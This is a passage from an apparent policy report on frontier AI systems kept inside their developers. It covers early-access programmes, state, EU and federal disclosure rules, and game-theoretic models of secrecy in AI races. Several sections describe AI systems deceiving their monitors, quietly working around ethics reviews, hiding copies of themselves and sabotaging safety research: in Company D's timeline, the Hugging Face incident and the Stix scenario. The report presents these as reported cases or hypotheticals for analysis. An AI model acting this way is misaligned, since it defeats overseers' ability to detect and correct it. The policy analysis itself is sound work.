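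A developer can make better use of that time by deciding in advance what has to happen before the next stage. For a hacking model, it might require that maintainers have patched 80% of the high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them, or that a named tester has failed to break the safeguards after a month of trying. It should also decide what it will do if a rival releases a similar model first. Without such conditions, the developer may choose when to end a restricted stage for marketing reasons.

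### Who gains from early access

The case for early access is strongest for organisations that maintain widely used software. When the OpenBSD or FFmpeg maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who have never heard of Project Glasswing. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and every user of that version got the fixes for free.

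The case is weaker for a company that mainly protects itself. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This is good for the bank and its customer, but a criminal who meets better defences there may try a bank outside the programme. Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use what they learn to improve the products they sell. Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models, got an early look at a competitor's best system. Anthropic's terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, which should have kept most of them from using the model to gain an advantage elsewhere in their business.

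Anthropic also gained publicity, close relationships with some of the world's largest companies, and evidence from real use before it sold a similar model to the public. It also held descriptions of thousands of unpatched flaws, and Zvi points out that in theory it could have exploited them. Nothing suggests that it did, but until the flaws are patched, everyone who uses the affected software has to trust the company not to exploit them.

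Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic chose its partners fairly. It declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included some in Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and other countries friendly to the United States, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechCrunch and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. A hospital elsewhere gets the same patches for shared software, but nobody scans the programs its own staff wrote. A full list of partners would let people check for favouritism, but thieves could also use it to choose whose login details to steal. The developer could avoid most of that danger by instead publishing its selection criteria and the number of applicants it accepted and rejected in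 each country and industry.

Early access would be far more valuable if the system could match the best human experts at everything. A drug company or a bank that had such a system three months before its competitors could use it to design products, hire fewer people and trade better, and its competitors would get no benefit comparable to a security patch. Terms that limit partners to one defensive purpose would matter even more. They would also be harder to enforce, because a request for help with security can look much like a request for help with ordinary software.

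## What must a developer tell a government about a system it has not released?

Most AI law places few duties on a developer that never lets outsiders use its system. The fullest reporting duties start when a company gives customers access to a model. But California already requires large developers to send it confidential summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. None of the three states requires a developer to tell the public that a private system exists.

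### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two thresholds. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

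If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about a month. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a model that stays inside the company does not require this report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

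California's requirements for large developers also cover models they have not released. Developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from their own use of their models, and how they secure unreleased weights. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

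The law counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. If a foreign government stole the weights of the strongest model in the world and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California.

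An incident that injures nobody counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only under this clause, if at all.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly, they narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to cases that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum equals about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that the bill classes as large.

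The revenue threshold also leaves out secret projects at companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence is probably one of these companies, since it still had no product in August 2026. Such a company would not have to send the quarterly summaries, however strong its model was, unless a richer company controlled it. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

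SB 53 treats lying more strictly than silence. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. A company can keep quiet about a private system, but it can't assure people that its models are harmless if it knows otherwise. Many cover stories would still be legal, such as the Omega Team's lies about who made its films, because they aren't statements about catastrophic risk.

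### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 replaced its text, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) copies most of California's wording, including both thresholds and the confidential summaries. The summaries go every three months to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule.

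New York also sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't wait until it is certain. But in a case like OpenAI's, where different people each held part of the evidence for weeks, it could still argue that the period had not started because nobody had put the facts together.

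Large developers will have to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They will have to give their name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not a list of their models. The office will publish a list of registered developers. It can also write further reporting rules, so it could later require developers to list their models without a new law.

New York's act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A developer could avoid it by keeping a private model and all its users outside the state.

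The governor of Illinois signed a third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It sets the same thresholds, requires the same regular summaries, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It also requires large developers to register.

The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result. It gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

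Registration and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law sets no separate date for the summaries or incident reports, so these appear to start in 2027.

The law firm believes the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three make up about 40% of the US AI market. That share gives the states strong leverage over companies that sell AI products. A developer that sells nothing has more freedom to choose where it works because it has no customers to lose.

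### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act has no separate rules for internal use, so whether it covers a private model depends on how several provisions interact. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) analyzes those provisions as they stood in January.

The Act covers a general-purpose model when a company places it on the market, which the developer of a private model never does. But it also covers an AI *system* that a company puts into service "for own use". According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. A company that connects a model to its code and tools, and lets staff in Europe work with it, has probably built such a system.

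The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this should not cover AI that speeds up work on commercial models. Their reading seems sensible, but it is untested and relies heavily on a recital, which has less force than an article. A developer could also avoid the question by keeping the model out of Europe.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act could oblige a developer to reveal that a particular private model exists. It requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. But the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market or puts a system into service, so the requirement may not apply to a developer that has done neither.

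Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, even if they never release the model. The detailed Model Report, which contains test results and describes what the model can do, is due only when a company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. But if a court accepted the argument from the recital, the detailed report might be due for internal models too.

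| Regime | What a private model triggers | Who receives it | Deadline for incidents | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Published framework, regular risk summaries, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The framework, and yearly anonymised totals |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, plus registration | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours | The framework, a list of developers, and yearly anonymised totals |
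| Illinois, from January 2027 | The same as New York, plus audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours | A list of developers and yearly totals, with the framework and redacted audits from 2028 |
| EU, if the Act applies | Notice of the model, safety framework, incident reports | European Commission | 2 to 15 days | At most a summary of the framework |

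### One model under four regimes

Suppose Company D, with $2 billion in annual revenue, has its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in New York, Chicago and Dublin. It trains a model above the threshold in January 2027. From 1 March, staff in all four offices use it for AI research, and the company never sells it.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What Company D owes the three states |
|---|---|---|
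| January | It trains the model | Registration in New York and Illinois, without any mention of the model |
| 1 March | Staff begin to use the model | No new report |
| 31 March | The company's chosen reporting date | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| 10 August | Staff find that the model has been deceiving its monitors during real work, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | A report to New York and Illinois by 13 August, and to California by 25 August |
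| 31 December | The model is still private | No transparency report |

The states may first hear about the model, if only indirectly, on 31 March. If Company D had filed its previous summaries on 28 February, the states might not have heard about it until the end of May. The summary doesn't have to name the model, describe its abilities or include any test data.

In the EU, the model's use in Dublin probably brings it under the Act. If so, the developer should have notified the Commission around the time the model passed 10^25 operations, which would be well before training ended. The August deception would require a report only if it met the Code's definition of a serious incident.

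If Company D had instead put the model on sale on 1 March, it would have had to publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, by that day. Because the company keeps the model private, the public learns less about it, even if it is the most capable model in the world.

### The three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how these laws treat internal models, and all of them appear in Company D's year.

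The first is unclear scope. California and New York require a developer to explain in its framework how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Illinois copied the phrase. Company D's staff might have tried the model on small tasks in February and relied on it for most of their research by April. Extensive use would then have no clear start date, and the company would probably choose the date that suits it.

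The second is that assessments describe a model at one moment, while an internal model can change every day. Customers dislike sudden changes to a product, so a company tends to update a public model in distinct versions. It has no such reason to keep a private one stable. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company may still owe no new disclosure, because its own framework determines which changes are large enough to require one.

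The regular summaries limit how old the state's information can get, but a model can improve a lot in three months. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, Company D's model would be about twice as efficient at choosing experiments by the end of June as it was in the March summary.

The third gap is that regulators can't ask about a system they have never heard of. If a company sells a dangerous product, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. None of this happens with an internal system. Kwon and Casper write that regulators need certain facts to establish that a law applies, but can't demand those facts until they have established that it does. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit their plans before and during testing.

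The circle is a real obstacle for a lesser-known company that rents its chips, but it matters less for the best-known companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are widely known to train frontier models, so officials know which companies to ask. They don't know which models to ask about, however, and they can't find out from New York's registration form.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, gives a more hopeful account of the law. It says the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and empowers the government to verify their claims. The law does rely on companies in this way, but it provides for little verification. The Office of Emergency Services can receive incident reports, review them and pass them on, but the law doesn't authorise it to inspect a company's computers, test its models or demand the data behind a summary.

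Ziosi and her co-authors accept that the law is only a first step. They write that California will need stronger evaluation and assessment, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Several of them have since joined organizations that will shape the law's effects or be affected by it, including the Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic.

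Illinois lawmakers approved annual audits after Kwon and Casper had finished their analysis. These audits should narrow the third gap from 2028. An auditor could compare Company D's internal risk assessments with its published framework and notice if the company had skipped an assessment. But the audits happen only once a year and check only compliance, so an auditor could find a company compliant even if its framework was weak.

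Kwon and Casper also explain why these gaps are hard to close. A company that uses a model to do research is putting it to work and developing it at the same time. A rule that covers every such use could burden ordinary experiments, most of which are harmless. A clearer definition of "extensively" would help, and legislators could write one fairly easily, but checking what a company runs on its own machines would be much harder.

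### What an employee can report

An insider could tell the state what a summary leaves out. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for such a report or using a contract to prevent it. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

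If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The employee can recover legal fees and ask a court for a quick order to stop the retaliation. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates on each investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the employee has accused.

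SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. At Company D, that would include a safety researcher but probably not a data-centre technician who notices that the company has moved most of its chips to an unknown project. The technician could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing it.

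SB 53 also limits protected reports to those made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and third-party evaluators such as METR aren't on the list. This is a weakness in the confidential reviews that AI companies have begun to allow, because an employee who speaks frankly to an outside assessor has no clear protection.

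Illinois gives covered employees similar rights and adds its emergency management agency to the list, but its AI law doesn't hold employers to California's demanding standard of proof. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

These protections cover an employee who has seen a serious danger or a broken rule, but not one who simply thinks the public should know that the company has built an extraordinary system. Keeping such a system private breaks none of the three state laws, so an employee who reveals it is not reporting a violation.

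### Washington's voluntary reviews

The federal government has no comparable law. Its main measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

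Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also ask whether a model still under development qualifies. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

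The 30 days are counted back from a planned release. Company D never plans one, so the government sees the model only if the company decides to show it. The order also tests only for hacking ability, so a system that excelled at AI research but was mediocre at breaking into computers might not be covered.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

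The agencies finished the framework for these reviews by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The thresholds are classified. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the framework itself is unclassified, but the government kept it private and showed a draft to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

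More than ten companies met officials the next day to review the framework, according to a Chinese financial news report, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The framework covers closed models but not open-weight ones.

The White House framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, and Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A company that was left out can't easily find out what the government would want to know about its unreleased system.

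### An order with legal force

In June the government also issued a direct order. It told Anthropic to cut off foreign users, which led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order was reportedly an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Five Democratic senators later questioned the legal basis for the restrictions and asked for clear rules instead of instructions that kept changing.

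Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, describes the result as "soft compliance". Taking part is voluntary in name, but a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security. OpenAI had also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This view is persuasive for models companies want to sell, because the government can block or delay the sale. It is less persuasive for a private system, especially one officials don't know about.

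The directive restricted who could use a model but didn't require Anthropic to disclose anything. It could still influence what other developers disclose. One company might brief officials early to avoid a shutdown three days after launch, while another might conclude that its best model is safer from interference if it is never launched.

SB 53 might not cover a secret project run with the federal government. The law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The federal government could therefore hire a company to build a first advanced system under a contract that requires secrecy, and California might learn nothing about it.

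### The September commitment

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", including some to monitor what the companies' models can do.

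Unlike the executive order, this could reach a private system, since a company can monitor and audit models it never plans to release. But "morally binding" means that no court can enforce it, and a company that broke its word would risk embarrassment only if someone outside found out. By contrast, the attorney general can take a developer to court for breaking SB 53, although the fine is small.

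### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties in the House have proposed a FRONTIER Act. Other federal bills would go further than the executive order by making tests compulsory. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft of a broader Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that outlines transparency rules and security testing.

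The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the federal government the deepest access of any measure that Kwon and Casper examined. The Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that stayed inside the company. Company D would arguably have to hand over its weights if the department asked, but the department might never know to ask if the company stayed silent.

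The companies disagree about what Congress should do, according to 高. Anthropic wants mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. Google favours an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the federal government, to check voluntary audits. OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace state laws. It plans to have several states pass similar laws first, then ask Congress to adopt them nationally.

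Disclosure about private systems would depend largely on which parts Congress kept, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress adopted a national standard that began at release and cancelled the state laws, large developers would no longer have to send any government in the United States regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

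## Does secrecy make the first system safer, and what should the public be told?

Whether lawmakers should demand more from developers depends partly on how secrecy affects safety. A developer that hides its best system may gain time to make it safe, or may shut out the people most likely to notice problems.

### The case for keeping quiet

The argument for secrecy has four steps.

1. News of a breakthrough makes rivals speed up, because it shows them that the thing can be done.
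2. The news also tells thieves whose model weights are worth stealing.
3. With rivals close behind, the leader has less time for safety work.
4. If the leader had more time, it would spend it on safety work.

People who make this argument rarely state its last step, but the conclusion depends on it. The point about theft is the weakest, because a developer can announce a system and still guard its weights.

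In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why the end of a race matters most. Some safety work may be possible only once the system is nearly finished. If that work takes six months and the leader is one month ahead, the leader has to skip the work or lose the lead. A safe version may also perform worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer far ahead of everyone else could use the slower system for a while and keep its lead.

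He also worried about the number of competitors. If each team near the frontier independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three teams and 88% with twenty. (The 10% is invented.)

However, Bostrom mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and research insights as soon as possible, which is far more than telling people that a system exists. He thinks openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals is probably good, and he is unsure about openness on capabilities. He also expects openness to make it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. His argument therefore gives a developer a good reason to keep its methods secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the system's existence.

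### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about close races mathematically. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team dislikes losing.

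In the public case, every team knows every other team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues give the answer but show little of the working, though the steps are easy to fill in. The leader is ahead by *D*.

- If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*.
- Overtaking is then worth at most *s* − *D* to the runner-up, because that is its chance of success.
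- Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
- The runner-up holds back if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps the runner-up from overtaking it, which is *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is at least *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 0.6. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level. Winning at that level would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so it gains nothing by trying. With a lead of 0.4, the leader could choose safety of 0.8.

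Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two cases in which teams know less. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. In the no-information case, it doesn't know even that, which they think resembles research where nobody can tell how hard AI is to build. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

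| μ | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues claim in their abstract that danger increases with what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas only partly support this. Ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge, but public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the first row, as they acknowledge later in the paper.

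Two examples with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5 show why. If the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.7, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 with public information, when both teams know both capabilities, and 0.6 with private information, when each knows only its own. A strong team that can't see its rival's capability assumes it is probably well ahead, so it takes more care. If the capabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, the leader chooses 0.8 with public information but only 0.33 with private information, because a middling team that can't see its rival's capability fears it is behind.

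None of the three cases quite describes a secret AI project, in which one team hides its progress while watching everyone else's. The mathematics also leaves out anything the public might do with the information, such as finding a flaw in the leader's safety work. So it can show a harm from disclosure to rivals, but not whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh that harm.

### Races that depend on luck

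In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck:

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and 98% when *m* is 20.

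Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is high, meaning luck plays little part. In the case they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the riskier arrangement once *m* passes 6. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chances, so even a leader with a close rival has less reason to cut them. The added risk from public information can also be tiny. With no luck at all, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% for both arrangements in the same case.

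According to the paper, *m* is likely to be high when researchers know which steps lead to success, as when a new technology improves on an existing one. Frontier AI seems to fit that description fairly well. An intelligence explosion could also turn a lead of weeks into an enormous one. So AI may be a case where telling close rivals where they stand makes the race more dangerous, which would weaken the case for openness.

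The same paper gives historical examples both for and against secrecy. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own satellite about four months later. Beginning in 1979, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. But secrecy about missiles did set off a race. Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal that nobody could check, and the US Air Force believed them. By 1961 the Americans had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4, and by 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

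Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't test it. The missile race also involved a bluff, which worked because outsiders couldn't verify the claim. An AI company could have the same effect on its rivals by hinting at a powerful private system without letting anyone test it.

### What a safety warning tells a rival

A developer may want to disclose only that its model has a dangerous ability, so that others can prepare. A rival can still infer that the developer is probably ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a developer with proof of a hazard decides whether to publish it, defenders respond by reducing the danger, and a rival decides whether to speed up.

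The most advanced developers have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay quiet about hazards more often. In Ding's worked example, 18% of advanced developers with evidence of a hazard publish it, compared with 28% of the others. Voluntary warnings therefore mislead the public, because the systems most worth hearing about are the most likely to be missing.

A reward for reporting, such as a subsidy or good publicity, leads to more warnings but also makes the rival speed up more often. In the example, with a moderate reward, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and warnings lower the risk of an accident by 0.024 percentage points overall. With a larger reward, the rival always speeds up, and warnings raise the risk by 0.077 percentage points.

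Ding then adds a confidential channel to the moderate case that lets a developer warn defenders without the rival finding out. Advanced developers now report 31% of the time, some of them confidentially. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in risk grows to 0.159 points. The inputs are all invented, so the sizes of these effects mean little, but the example shows how confidential reports could complement public ones. The result also depends on the channel not leaking.

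Secrecy may give a leading company time to pause on its own, but it makes it much harder for all the companies to pause together. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that face a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high compared with the profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did. If the firms can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each carries on in the hope that another will give up first.

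### Too few people to judge

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think openness would be bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI to seize power. In an essay for the AI Futures Project on secret AGI, he explains why he changed his mind.

His main objection to secrecy is that only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the newest systems could be trusted. An even smaller group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. They would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because any of them could leak information.

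Some of the decisions would be technical, such as whether to spend a lot of time and money on a redesign that might let people read the system's thoughts. Others would be political, such as whether the system should always obey its official instructions or alert the public if its owners become corrupt, and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagree.

Kokotajlo divides alignment failures into two kinds, according to whether they lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide access, a single failure that it hides could be catastrophic. He also lists kinds of misalignment that insiders would be badly placed to spot. A system might have exactly the goals its makers intended, with terrible effects that nobody foresaw, or it might faithfully reflect its makers' vanity and recklessness. He thinks the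 most likely result of a secret project is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

That last claim is a guess, and his own historical example is less discouraging than he suggests. Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A small group did the calculations in secret and correctly concluded that the test was safe. But the physicists had well-tested equations. Kokotajlo points out that nobody has similar laws for predicting what goals a large AI model will learn, so a small group working on AI has less to help it correct its mistakes.

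Secrecy would be dangerous even if the system were perfectly obedient, because a tiny group would control it. Kokotajlo doesn't assume that these people start out with bad intentions, but they might fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid it. He once thought the best protection was for good people to build such a system first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power.

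### Two ways a hidden system could go wrong

Stix and colleagues describe how each of these dangers might develop. In one scenario, a company tells an AI system to improve its AI research. The system cuts training costs by two-thirds, so the company gives it harder work, more computing power and more freedom. Ethics reviews and arguments over its objectives slow it down, so it learns to work around them quietly, and each success reinforces the habit. Eventually it hides copies of itself and interferes with safety research. By the time anyone notices, it may be too late to regain control.

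Faster research would leave less time to notice what is happening. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They imagine an AI system that "triples" this rate, which they take to mean a ninefold improvement a year, and conclude that the company would make a year of normal progress in six months. This understates their own assumption, because a ninefold improvement (3 × 3) is only two years of normal progress. Tripling the rate would fit three years of normal progress into one, a 27-fold improvement, and the company would make a year's progress in four months.

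In the other scenario, people misuse a system that works as intended. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's newest system and gradually use it to increase their own power. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plot. With enough capable AI systems, the plotters would need far fewer people, and outsiders might see no warning signs.

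Both scenarios are hypothetical, and each needs many things to go wrong in a row. But the early parts of the first are less speculative now, because OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded some of the behaviors behind the Hugging Face incident. There is much less evidence for the coup scenario. The reasons to take it seriously are how bad a coup would be and how little outsiders could see.

### Do rivals need the news?

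Kokotajlo now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can no matter what the leader announces. If he is right, secrecy gains the leader little time.

Recent evidence suggests that news of a breakthrough can change what a company works on even if it is already racing. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A company with a fixed number of chips can't do more work in response to an announcement, but it can drop its less promising projects and copy the one that succeeded.

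But the news in that case was a rumour, not an announcement. A secret project that leaks to its competitors has the drawbacks of both secrecy and disclosure, because rivals speed up while the public and most safety researchers still know nothing. Competitors also have better sources than the public, because their staff know one another and can recognise a meaningful hint.

The effect on rivals also depends on what the developer discloses. If it announces that its model passed a test of research skill, rivals learn that the result is possible and perhaps that they are behind. A description of the training method would help them far more. A list of the model's misbehaviors would help them little, except to avoid the same mistakes, which would be welcome.

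### Would the leader use the time for safety?

A hidden lead makes the system safer only if the developer uses it to work on safety. Companies sometimes slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 to improve security. But OpenAI's executives put speed first when two employees warned them about poor monitoring.

If only the developer knows about its lead, it can use that lead however it likes, and nobody outside can object. It might spend six months studying the system's goals, or it might use the time to build a still stronger system and turn a small lead into a decisive one. The second option would tempt anyone who believed that the winner would take everything.

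The leader may not know that it is ahead. If every developer keeps its best system private, each has to guess how far the others have got, and fear of their progress leads it to rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

There is also fairly good evidence that outsiders catch problems insiders miss. Amazon researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards that earlier testers had missed, and a METR researcher found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. However, these researchers had access to the systems, and just telling the public that a powerful model exists would not have led to either finding.

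On balance, developers have good reason to keep weights, training methods and the details of unfixed weaknesses secret. The case for hiding a system's existence, general level of ability and known risks looks weak, at least when the developer is good at keeping the rest secret. In a very close race, publishing exact scores could still do harm.

### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for what a developer should disclose about models it uses internally. They sort the information into four categories and consider the possible downsides of each disclosure for the developer.

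| Category | Examples | Main cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, relation to public models, share of computing used | Shows rivals the company's strategy and may push them to race | Tell regulators first, publish later or in summary |
| Usage | Kinds of task, how long the model works unsupervised, share of code that people review | Exposes methods and attracts criticism | Publish a summary, give details to trusted outsiders |
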